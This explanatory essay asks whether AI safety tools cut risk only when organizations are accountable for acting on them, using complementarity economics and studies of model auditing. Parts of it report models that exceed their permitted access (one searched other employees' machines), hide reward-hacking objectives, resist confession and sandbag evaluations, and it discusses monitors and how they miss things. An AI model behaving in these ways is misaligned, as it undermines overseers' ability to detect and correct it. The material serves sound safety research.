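# Do AI safety tools reduce risk only when organizations are accountable for acting on them?

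## What the question means and what would answer it

AI safety tools are technical methods for finding or blocking dangerous behaviour in AI models. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tools during training, before release and while customers use the model. They worry, for instance, that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or get out of its test environment and into other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, says that companies and governments rely partly on tests for dangerous behaviour when making highly consequential release decisions.

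A test result changes nothing until someone acts on it, which usually takes time or money. So it matters whether safety tools lower risk by themselves or only where there is organizational accountability, meaning that named people are answerable for acting on what the tools show. If tools do nothing without accountability, a better test is wasted on a company where nobody has to respond to it, but if they only lower risk by less, the test is still worth having and the remaining question is how much difference accountability makes.

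### Tools that inform and tools that act

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could act stealthily and how much it understood about its own situation. It did poorly, and the company argued from this that the model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed that argument and found that the results only weakly supported the claim about the model in real use. Developers can also test the same model before and after adding safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, explains that the first evaluation shows the worst case and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

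Monitoring means checking a model's or a user's activity during training, testing or use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several automated layers, in which AI reviewers and investigators examine what the company's own models are doing, followed by human responders. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which a model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company describes everything they missed as low in severity. In one missed case, a model searched through other live machines, including (without success) some that belonged to other employees. Whether that counts as low severity is a matter of judgement that a monitor can't settle.

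Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. For example, the bottom layer of OpenAI's monitoring consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers inside the network as it runs for patterns associated with misconduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes monitors of this type as an efficient way to detect deception, but not yet robust or reliable.

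All of these are mostly informing tools. An informing tool produces a signal that a person or process must then act on. An acting tool, such as a filter that withholds dangerous answers or a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), changes or blocks behaviour without waiting for anyone's decision. One system can include both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes arrangements that automatically halt a training job if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet. The company can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic halt is an acting tool, but the 35-second cutoff depends on someone giving the order.

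The distinction matters because the answer may differ between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Such a filter keeps blocking requests even in a badly run company.

Somebody still has to install a safety tool and leave it on. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the view of two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that internal safeguards often "have not been deployed". The oil and gas industry has a similar problem. Rowe and Shaw, in *Are You as Safe as You Think You Are?*, propose a score for how effective a plant's safety barriers are, and a barrier that staff have overridden scores zero, regardless of its other merits.

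### The four parts of accountability

Decision rights are the authority to make a given choice, such as stopping a test or delaying a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that this means the power to stop, not just to recommend a stop or ask for a delay. They compare it to a rocket launch, where the controller polls every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

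Incentives are what people stand to gain or lose by acting on a warning, and many of them discourage action. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing, which a rival that skips the monitoring can use for other work. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that competition pushes companies to race ahead and neglect thorough safety practice, and they look to legal liability to counter that pressure.

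Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, under set conditions and time limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a concern go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline for each step.

Outside scrutiny, meaning checks by people the company does not control, is limited. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a system in which AI companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

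Any of the four can exist only on paper. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) states that a person named on a form provides no effective oversight if they lack visibility, time to act or a working stop control. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish having to explain a decision from facing consequences for it, and write that the name on a record is "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

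### From detection to action

Process engineers have a useful way to separate the role of tools from the role of organizations. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, object to safety diagrams that list an emergency shutdown valve as a barrier against an accident, because the valve can't stop one alone. The barrier consists of a pressure sensor that detects the problem, a controller that decides what to do, and the valve that acts. Rowe and Shaw make the same point about flame detectors, noting that the barrier fails if any one of the three elements fails.

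In a company, the person who sees a signal often lacks the authority to respond to it, so they have to report it to someone who can decide what to do.

| Step | What happens at an AI developer | Where accountability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An evaluation, monitor or probe flags dangerous behaviour | Incentives affect how hard staff look; outsiders can check the quality of the test |
| Report | Staff pass the signal on | Escalation rules fix who must hear of it, and by when |
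| Decide | Someone chooses to stop, delay, repair or carry on | Decision rights fix who chooses; incentives tilt the choice |
| Act | Engineers halt the run, repair the model or withhold it | Decision rights give them permission; outsiders can confirm that they did it |

The share of dangerous episodes a company prevents depends on the success rates of all the steps multiplied together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous episodes, staff pass on 80 per cent of the flags, a manager steps in on 50 per cent of those, and the intervention works 90 per cent of the time. The company then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32 per cent, of the episodes. A better monitor that flags 99 per cent raises this to about 36 per cent. With the old monitor, a manager who steps in 80 per cent of the time raises it to about 52 per cent. In practice the steps also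 affect one another, since staff who expect a manager to ignore them may stop reporting.

Tools that act on their own leave fewer steps to people. A content filter, for example, detects, decides and acts in software. Some physical barriers need none of these steps. Rowe and Shaw's example is a bund, the wall around a storage tank that holds a spill whether or not anyone has noticed it. A working sandbox is somewhat similar.

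### Four claims

The strong claim, the necessity claim, is that safety tools bring no benefit without organizational accountability. For an informing tool, this means the later steps of the chain never succeed unless accountability is in place. Hardly anyone makes the claim without qualification. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest, holding that technical control gives "little protection" unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it, but they concede that the theories behind their proposals do not establish that the proposals will work. Barrett and colleagues set out a case that evaluations are "fundamentally insufficient" without assurance of the organization and its processes. Their case concerns what can justify deploying a model that might cause severe harm, and an evaluation that falls well short of justifying deployment can still prevent some harm.

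There is also some evidence that accountability is not strictly necessary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates accountability under voluntary commitments as failing, yet records that several AI companies have delayed or restricted releases because of their own evaluations. How much this proves depends on what counts as accountability. The companies did not have to answer to any outside body, but someone inside presumably had the authority to delay. If acting on a warning is enough to make someone accountable, the claim that accountability is necessary becomes true by definition and untestable. A fair test has to establish who was accountable before the warning arrived.

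The complementarity claim, that tools bring more benefit with accountability than without it, is weaker and has far more support among people who write about AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats governance as the core of risk management, the part that helps the other parts work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from industrial disasters, argues that documentation of AI systems becomes a reliable safety practice only within a broader safety culture, and that teams that fill it in afterwards are just completing a formality. Companies' own plans also tend to support the claim. The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* include operational practices and incident investigations alongside technical safeguards.

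Accountability also depends on safety tools. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls much safety policy without evaluations "a blunt instrument", because a rule tied to a model's level of risk needs a way to measure that level. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies has run ahead of the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Even simpler measurements can vary widely with the method used, and an executive who has to answer for the result would want to know which number to act on. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

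A rival view is that tools and accountability are substitutes, so each adds less when the other is present. Nobody seems to defend this outright for AI, but it finds some support in defence in depth, the practice of layering independent safeguards so that one still works when another fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this practice to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections although none is perfect. If two layers stop many of the same infections, the second prevents fewer than it would alone. Rowe and Shaw offer a clearer example. A pipe of ordinary carbon steel resists corrosion only as long as staff keep topping up and dosing a protective chemical, whereas a suitable corrosion-resistant alloy needs no such attention. A sandbox that no model could escape might similarly replace diligence at an AI company, so substitution is more plausible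 for acting tools than for informing ones.

The other rival claim is that tools can do harm by giving false assurance. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), benchmark scores can become de facto grounds for deploying a model while missing the failures that matter most. A model may deliberately underperform on a test, or its safety scores may rise simply because it has become more capable, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses as "safetywashing". The same objection applies to acting tools. A filter can make a system's outputs safe while leaving the underlying model as dangerous as before, which is one reason *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns of a false sense of security.

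This has happened in process safety. Johnson and colleagues show a drilling contractor's diagram with 52 supposed barriers, although proper rules usually leave between one and five on each path to an accident. When Rowe and Shaw cut down such diagrams, in several cases from more than ten barriers on a line to two or three, some experienced engineers and managers said they felt less sure their plant was safe, even though the plant had not changed. This is evidence only about how people feel. The harmful version of the claim also requires evidence that people who feel safer take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

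### The comparison that would settle it

The ideal test would randomly assign many comparable AI developers to four groups: one with the tool only, one with accountability only, one with both, and one with neither. Each claim predicts a different pattern of results, which the table illustrates with invented counts of serious incidents per hundred model releases.

| Claim | Neither | Tool only | Accountability only | Both | Incidents the tool prevents without accountability | Incidents the tool prevents with accountability |
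|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 20 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Complementarity | 20 | 17 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Substitutes | 20 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| False assurance | 20 | 24 | 16 | 8 | −4 | 8 |

Three of the four rows start at 20 and end at 8. A study that only compares companies that have both tools and accountability with companies that have neither therefore cannot distinguish necessity, complementarity and false assurance. Data on the "tool only" group would distinguish them, but companies have the least reason to advertise that they belong to that group. The "accountability only" group is plausible because people can be held accountable for responding to user complaints and staff concerns without any special tool.

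No such test of AI labs exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one, because the worst outcomes are rare, companies copy one another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the safety policies of only twelve developers. The report also finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own policies.

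That leaves several kinds of partial evidence, and those closest to AI labs tend to be the least controlled. Economic theory can predict when one practice should raise the value of another, and what traces this would leave in data. Controlled tests of AI tools measure efficacy, meaning how well a tool works under test conditions. They provide evidence about the detection step, or about the whole chain if the tool acts by itself. The effectiveness of a tool that only informs people, meaning what it achieves in ordinary use, also depends on the people further along the chain. Field experiments outside AI can change who must answer for a warning while keeping the warning the same. Data on firms cover many organizations at once, but well-run firms may adopt good tools and good management together, which makes the effects hard to separate. Hospitals and banks show what happens when different organizations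 use the same tool. Incident reports let readers trace a warning to the point where it stopped, but warnings that worked are seldom reported. Developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on which risks call for which tests and decisions, can be compared with what the developers actually do. Outside reviews and audits can show whether a company changes course when outsiders examine its work.

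## Economic theory: when two practices are worth more together

Economists call two practices complements when each adds more benefit if the other is also present. Francis Edgeworth introduced the idea into economics in 1881, according to Ennen and Richter's *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2009), a review of research on complementary practices in organizations. Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott developed the mathematics in unpublished work in the 1960s, and Topkis published the first results in 1978. Milgrom and Roberts's *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) used this approach to explain why manufacturers were adopting advanced equipment, making a wider range of products, stressing quality, responding faster to the market and reorganizing, all at the same time. Milgrom and Roberts extended the argument in a 1995 paper on how strategy and structure fit together. Brynjolfsson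 and Milgrom's *Complementarity in Organizations* is a chapter on the subject in *The Handbook of Organizational Economics* (2012).

None of this work is about preventing accidents, but the definitions apply to any two practices that a company can have or lack.

### The definition

Let B(tool, accountability) be the harm a company averts, writing 1 for a practice that is present and 0 for one that is absent. B(1,0) is then the harm averted with the tool but without accountability. The two practices are complements if

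B(1,1) − B(0,1) > B(1,0) − B(0,0).

The left side is what the tool adds in an accountable company, and the right side is what it adds in an unaccountable one. If the inequality is reversed, the practices are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the combined benefit of the practices is the sum of their separate benefits.

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give the general version, which covers any number of practices. They call a function f supermodular if, for any two combinations x and y,

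f(x) − f(x∧y) ≤ f(x∨y) − f(y),

where x∧y takes the lower level of each practice and x∨y the higher. Let x be "tool only" and y be "accountability only". Then x∧y is "neither", x∨y is "both", and the formula turns into the inequality above, except that it also allows the two sides to be equal. The practices don't have to come in smooth quantities, which suits a choice such as whether to give a safety team the power to stop a release. It is enough that a company can have more or less of each.

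Complementarity is symmetric. Rearranging the terms gives B(1,1) − B(1,0) > B(0,1) − B(0,0), so if accountability makes tools more valuable, tools also make accountability more valuable.

Accountability is necessary if a tool adds nothing in a company without it, that is, if B(1,0) = B(0,0). Proving that tools and accountability are complements does not prove this, because a tool may be worth far more with accountability and still be worth something without it. But if a tool does nothing without accountability and some good with it, the two are complements.

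### A warning that someone must act on

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's models would cause 100 units of harm if nobody stepped in. Staff notice 80 per cent of the dangers with a monitoring tool and 10 per cent without it. An accountable company acts on 90 per cent of the dangers its staff notice, and an unaccountable one on 20 per cent. Every action works. Multiplying the two rates gives the harm averted:

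- with neither practice, 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 units;
- with accountability only, 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 units;
- with the tool only, 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 units;
- with both, 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 units.

The tool adds 14 units in the unaccountable company and 63 in the accountable one. The tool and accountability are therefore complements, but the tool helps even without accountability. In this example, a company that could have only one of them would do better to choose the tool.

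In this example, the necessity claim is false whatever the numbers, as long as the unaccountable company acts on some of its warnings. But if the company acted on only 2 per cent of them, the tool would add 1.4 units, and a regulator deciding where to spend effort could treat the claim as true. Much of the disagreement over the two claims therefore depends on how often companies act on warnings when they don't have to.

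The case for complementarity is weaker than the example suggests, because the example assumes that accountability doesn't affect how many dangers staff notice. People who must answer for accidents may look harder for danger. If accountable staff noticed 70 per cent of dangers without the tool, they would avert 63 units. The tool would then add only 9 units, against 14 in the unaccountable company, so the two practices would be substitutes. They become substitutes once accountable staff notice more than about 64 per cent of dangers without the tool. Staff seem unlikely to notice that many when the dangers are buried in long activity logs or in a network's internal computations, but they might when users report the dangers.

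### A filter beside another safeguard

The calculation is different for tools that stop harm directly. Suppose that, out of 100 units of harm, a filter alone would block 80 and a separate safeguard, such as a team that reviews suspicious accounts, would stop 50. If the two work independently, together they stop 90, because the safeguard catches half of the 20 units that get past the filter. The filter prevents 80 units when used alone but only 40 more when added to the safeguard, so the two are substitutes.

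This result doesn't require the safeguards to be independent. If each caught as much as possible of what the other missed, they would stop all 100 units, and the filter would still add only 50. This example differs from the monitoring one because either safeguard can stop the harm alone, whereas a warning and a response must both succeed.

Accountability could both supply the separate safeguard, which makes the filter less valuable, and keep the filter switched on, which makes it more valuable. Suppose the unaccountable company leaves its filter off half the time. The filter then averts 40 units there, the same as it adds in the accountable company, so the two practices are neither complements nor substitutes.

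### A tool that makes a company bolder

If the unaccountable company in the monitoring example takes 30 per cent more risk because it owns the tool, for instance by releasing models sooner, potential harm rises from 100 to 130 units. The company still averts 16 per cent of it, so actual harm is 130 × 0.84, or about 109 units. Actual harm is 98 units for a company with neither practice, so buying the tool has increased harm.

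An increase of about 17 per cent in potential harm would cancel the tool's benefit in the unaccountable company. In the accountable company, potential harm would have to more than triple, because that company stops much more of it.

| Invented case | Neither | Tool only | Other practice only | Both | Tool adds alone | Tool adds with the other practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and accountability | 2 | 16 | 9 | 72 | 14 | 63 |
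| Filter and separate safeguard | 0 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Monitor and accountability, with 30 per cent more risk in the "tool only" company | 2 | −9 | 9 | 72 | −11 | 63 |

The figures are units of harm averted, relative to the original 100. In the last row, the tool and accountability are still complements, and more strongly than before. The two can therefore be complements whether the tool helps an unaccountable company, does nothing for it or harms it.

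Milgrom and Roberts noticed that when practices are complements, each change can be unprofitable by itself even though all of them together would be profitable. *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012) quotes their warning that changing a few elements at a time "may even have negative payoffs". Their main example in the 1994 essay is Japan. Attempts to import single Japanese business practices into other countries had often failed in part or completely, while some companies that adopted many of the practices at about the same time did well. They call the essay interpretive, and it contains no formal model of the Japanese economy, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

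They also argue that organizations can rarely change everything at once, so performance may get worse partway through a change, and managers may then abandon it even though finishing it would have improved performance. An AI company that installed a monitor before deciding who should respond to its alerts might similarly see costs and false alarms before any benefits, and switch the monitor off.

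### The weakest step

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a set of tasks that must all go right. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. A worker's quality, q, is the share of a product's value that remains, on average, after the worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product completely. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where n is the number of tasks.

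The gain from improving one task therefore depends on the quality of all the others. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting cuts output, and the return to skill in every other task, by 75 per cent, so workers in those other tasks have less reason to improve. In the monitoring example, each extra percentage point of dangers noticed averts 0.9 units of harm in the accountable company and 0.2 in the other, so an engineer has much more to gain from building a better monitor at the accountable company.

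The model also implies that skilled workers end up at the same firms, since a firm with skilled people in most tasks will pay the most for a skilled person in the last one. By analogy, good tools and strong accountability should cluster in the same AI labs. But Kremer's firms lose money when a product fails, while an AI lab may not pay for most of the harm its models do to outsiders. It could therefore keep buying excellent monitors and ignoring them.

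In a version where tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled workers take the later stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. That is a reason to worry most about who makes the final release decision, since a manager who dismisses a sound warning wastes the evaluation and everyone's effort in reporting it.

Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one at the same task. This fits detection poorly, since two independent monitors that each catch half of all dangers together catch three-quarters. It may fit decisions better, depending on the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three levels of escalation. If each level independently has a 50 per cent chance of backing a stop, the chance of a stop is 87.5 per cent when any one level can order it and 12.5 per cent when all three must agree. Adding people to an escalation procedure can therefore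 make a stop much more or much less likely.

Taken literally, the O-ring model supports the necessity claim only when the quality of some step is zero. Kremer proposed the model to explain differences in wages and output between countries, and acknowledged that each of the patterns it fits may have several causes.

### Rewarding what a company can measure

The discussion so far has treated accountability as either present or absent. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show why its design matters. They start from a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach the narrow skills on the test instead.

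In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure results in only one of them. The worker's fatigue depends only on total effort, and the worker will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will split the effort as the employer asks. Once the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task earns extra pay, so the worker puts all the effort into it. If the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the job is worthless without it, the best bonus is zero, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

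In a less extreme case, where effort on one task only partly displaces effort on the other, the best bonus for a worker indifferent to risk is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. So the employer should base the bonus on the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If more of one kind of effort makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger.

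An AI lab can count the evaluations its staff complete and the warnings they close more easily than the hours they spend considering which dangers the evaluations miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that bonuses based on those counts would draw effort away from the search for unknown dangers. Such bonuses could also lead staff to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving students answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. A lab employee with a similar incentive could train a model on the questions in a safety test, or raise the threshold at which a monitor issues a warning.

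Badly designed accountability might in this way weaken the tool. If the company in the monitoring example still acts on 90 per cent of warnings but score-chasing reduces the share of dangers noticed, that share would have to fall from 80 per cent to below 18 per cent before the company did worse than one with the tool and no accountability. At least with these numbers, quite flawed incentives could still be better than no accountability.

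A more familiar conflict is between speed and safety. On-time releases are easier to measure than prevented accidents, so a manager who is responsible for both and earns a bonus for releasing on time has a reason to neglect safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, giving one person the measurable work with strong incentives and another person the rest. They also find that each task should have only one person responsible for it. This suggests that a lab should have a safety lead on fixed pay make the decision about risk, rather than a product manager who may earn a bonus for speed. Their economic model has only two workers, and they say they needed extra assumptions to make the problem tractable.

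Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model predicts. Electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of extra sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to the risk that managers with strong short-term incentives would neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

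The model also supports developing better safety tools, because an employer can safely reward one task more strongly when the other tasks become easier to measure. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour would give a company a sound standard to hold people to, and would make a bonus for speed less risky.

### Why complementarity is hard to detect

Checking whether companies with both practices do unusually well can mislead, as Athey and Stern (1998) explain in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*. Companies choose their practices based partly on things they know about themselves that researchers cannot observe. If the same hidden feature makes both practices attractive, companies will adopt them together whether or not either practice makes the other more useful.

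Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab with careless leaders and neither practice has 20 serious incidents. A tool prevents 2 of them and accountability prevents another 2, whether or not the lab has the other practice. Careful leaders prevent another 8 in ways researchers can't see. Careless leaders adopt one practice at most, and careful leaders always adopt both. Researchers would find 20 incidents with neither practice, 18 with either one and 8 with both. The tool would appear to prevent 2 incidents without accountability and 10 with it, which looks like strong complementarity, although it actually prevents 2 in both cases.

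Studies can also underestimate the benefit of combining two practices. If labs adopted both only after a disaster, and the labs that had disasters were the most dangerous ones, the data might not show a real benefit. Athey and Stern find that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how their unobserved returns are correlated. Several common methods can be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

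They propose modeling a company's choice of practices together with its results. This requires something that influences the choice but is unrelated to the hidden returns. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, notes that their paper contains no data analysis but has influenced many empirical studies. *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, for example, uses differences in how Canadian regions tax high incomes, which change how attractive performance pay is without changing a company's management. It found that performance pay and decentralized decision-making are complements.

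Correcting for hidden differences between companies doesn't always support the theory. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* followed companies over time and found no substantial complementarity between computers and redesigned work. For AI labs, a comparable outside influence might be a law that forced some of them to adopt a tool and changed nothing else about them. Few laws have such isolated effects, and with so few frontier developers, the statistical evidence would be weak.

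### What 73 studies found

Ennen and Richter searched 80 leading journals for the years 1988 to 2008 and asked other researchers for unpublished work. From 1,413 papers they kept 73 that tested complementarity against evidence. Forty-three found only complementary effects, 24 found a mixture, and 6 found no complementarity where it was expected, or found the reverse. The results varied sharply with the type of study.

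| Type of study | Only complementary effects | Mixed | No complementarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few practices, tested against one another | 19 | 20 | 5 | 44 |
| Whole systems of practices | 24 | 4 | 1 | 29 |

The contrast is clearest in research on how companies manage their staff. Three of the studies tested between four and ten pairs of practices, such as training combined with profit sharing, and each found only one complementary pair. Three others looked at much the same practices but compared them in bundles of eight to ten, and found that companies with the full bundle did better.

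Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity is a property of whole systems, and that a study of two practices may miss it because a third element is absent. They cite Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi's (1997) study of steel finishing lines, which found that adding a few practices to an existing set could reduce performance and that only the comprehensive system brought the full benefit.

Hidden differences in management quality could also explain the results of whole-system studies. These studies mostly compare companies that have all the practices with companies that have few, and those are the companies likely to differ most in management quality. The studies can't show which practices matter, or whether a company with one of them would have done nearly as well. The formal theory also poses a problem for Ennen and Richter's reading. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a system is supermodular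 only if every pair of practices passes the test for complementarity while the others stay fixed. If many pairs are substitutes, the system doesn't fit the definition, however well it performs.

Porter and Siggelkow argue in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* that whether two practices are complements can depend on a third. In their example, a clothing chain could let its shops order stock daily and could also deliver daily. Each change makes the other more valuable, but only if the shops track sales as they happen. Otherwise, staff lack the information to order sensibly every day. Similarly, a good monitor and a manager with the power to stop a training run may not make each other more useful if no one passes the monitor's warnings to the manager in time.

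This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no complementarity can always blame a missing third element. Ennen and Richter object that the theory offers hardly any predictions about which practices will be complements or when. Researchers have to infer complementarity from its effects. In the abstract of the later journal version, which Foss (2010) reproduced in *Ennen and Richter on Complementarity*, they concede that the conceptual work does not yet amount to a theory with specific predictions.

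In the review, complementarity appeared more often between different kinds of things, such as a technology and a company's policies, than between similar ones. This offers modest support for the idea that a monitor and a rule about who must respond to it may be complementary. But the evidence is indirect. The 73 studies include no experiments, and only one, a case study of the clothing company Liz Claiborne, followed an organization over a long period. Almost all of them concern businesses, and they mostly measure success by performance such as productivity, which companies already have their own reasons to improve.

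## Controlled tests of AI safety tools

The distinction between efficacy and effectiveness comes from medicine. Efficacy is how well a treatment works in a trial, where staff choose suitable patients and check that they take every dose. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary care, and it is often lower because patients forget their pills. A vaccine may also protect people less in ordinary use, for instance because clinics store it badly or the virus changes, but once injected it works without anyone making another decision. A scan for tumours, by contrast, helps only if a doctor reads it and treats the patient.

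A filter that blocks dangerous answers is like the vaccine, and a search for hidden flaws in a model is like the scan. Even the efficacy of AI safety tools is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques.

### Searching for a planted flaw

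Nobody knows for certain what hidden aims, if any, a commercial model has, so researchers plant one in a model and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The exercise shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

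Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 per cent. Anthropic also used these agents to help audit real models such as Claude 4, though this does not by itself show that they affected a release decision.

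One planted flaw is a small sample. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or claiming that code written to cheat its tests is a full solution. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

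With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, and needed no access to the audited model's internals. Interpretability tools did worse than this tool. On the models that were easiest to audit, five of them averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat. One tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent because the models often reported faults they didn't have.

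Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. The agent never used the basic version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. In another case, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming contests, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent had no release deadline or bonus at stake, so holding someone accountable for the result would not obviously have fixed this. A better-designed tool fixed part of the problem by generating the varied inputs that the agent had failed to try.

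### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

An auditor can also fail by raising false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognize sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities during an evaluation. One team trained two models to underperform and gave three harmless models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging.

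The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Labeling all five harmless would have gotten three right. Probes of the models' internals showed deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found the results hard to trust. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, the team classified two of the five correctly.

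The most useful result was that training on a single correct example of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, rather than wait until they can detect it reliably. A company that did so would get a more accurate test score without having to determine whether the model had been sandbagging.

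The test involved one team of investigators, whose opponents had deliberately built models to fool it. Sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to find. The test may also overstate how well the repair would work in practice, because these models underperformed unless they saw a password, and a model that underperformed for reasons of its own might be harder to correct.

### Why the scores are a ceiling

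Controlled tests of tools that only inform people measure detection alone. The experimenter reads every result, which amounts to assuming that a company acts successfully on every finding. A real company can't do better than that, so the share of dangers a tool finds in a test is the most it could prevent at a company facing the same dangers.

The best tool in *AuditBench* increased the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. The two invented companies from the theory above act on 90 and 20 per cent of the dangers their staff notice. If their models had the same mix of flaws, this tool would prevent about 20 more dangers per hundred in the first company and 4.5 in the second. The experiment cannot show which company is closer to a real AI lab. Its result is consistent with complementarity, and also with the necessity claim if unaccountable companies never act on what they find.

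The *AuditBench* scores are also generous because the judging model had the right answer and could look for it among ten guesses. A manager who received the same list would not know which guess to believe, and might reasonably do nothing. Taylor and colleagues set a standard closer to a manager's needs. To win, investigators had to assign at least a 90 per cent probability of guilt to each guilty model and no more than 50 per cent to each innocent one, with evidence that a referee found clear. The investigators failed, which suggests that some warnings go unheeded because they aren't good enough to act on. To an outsider, this would look much like poor accountability.

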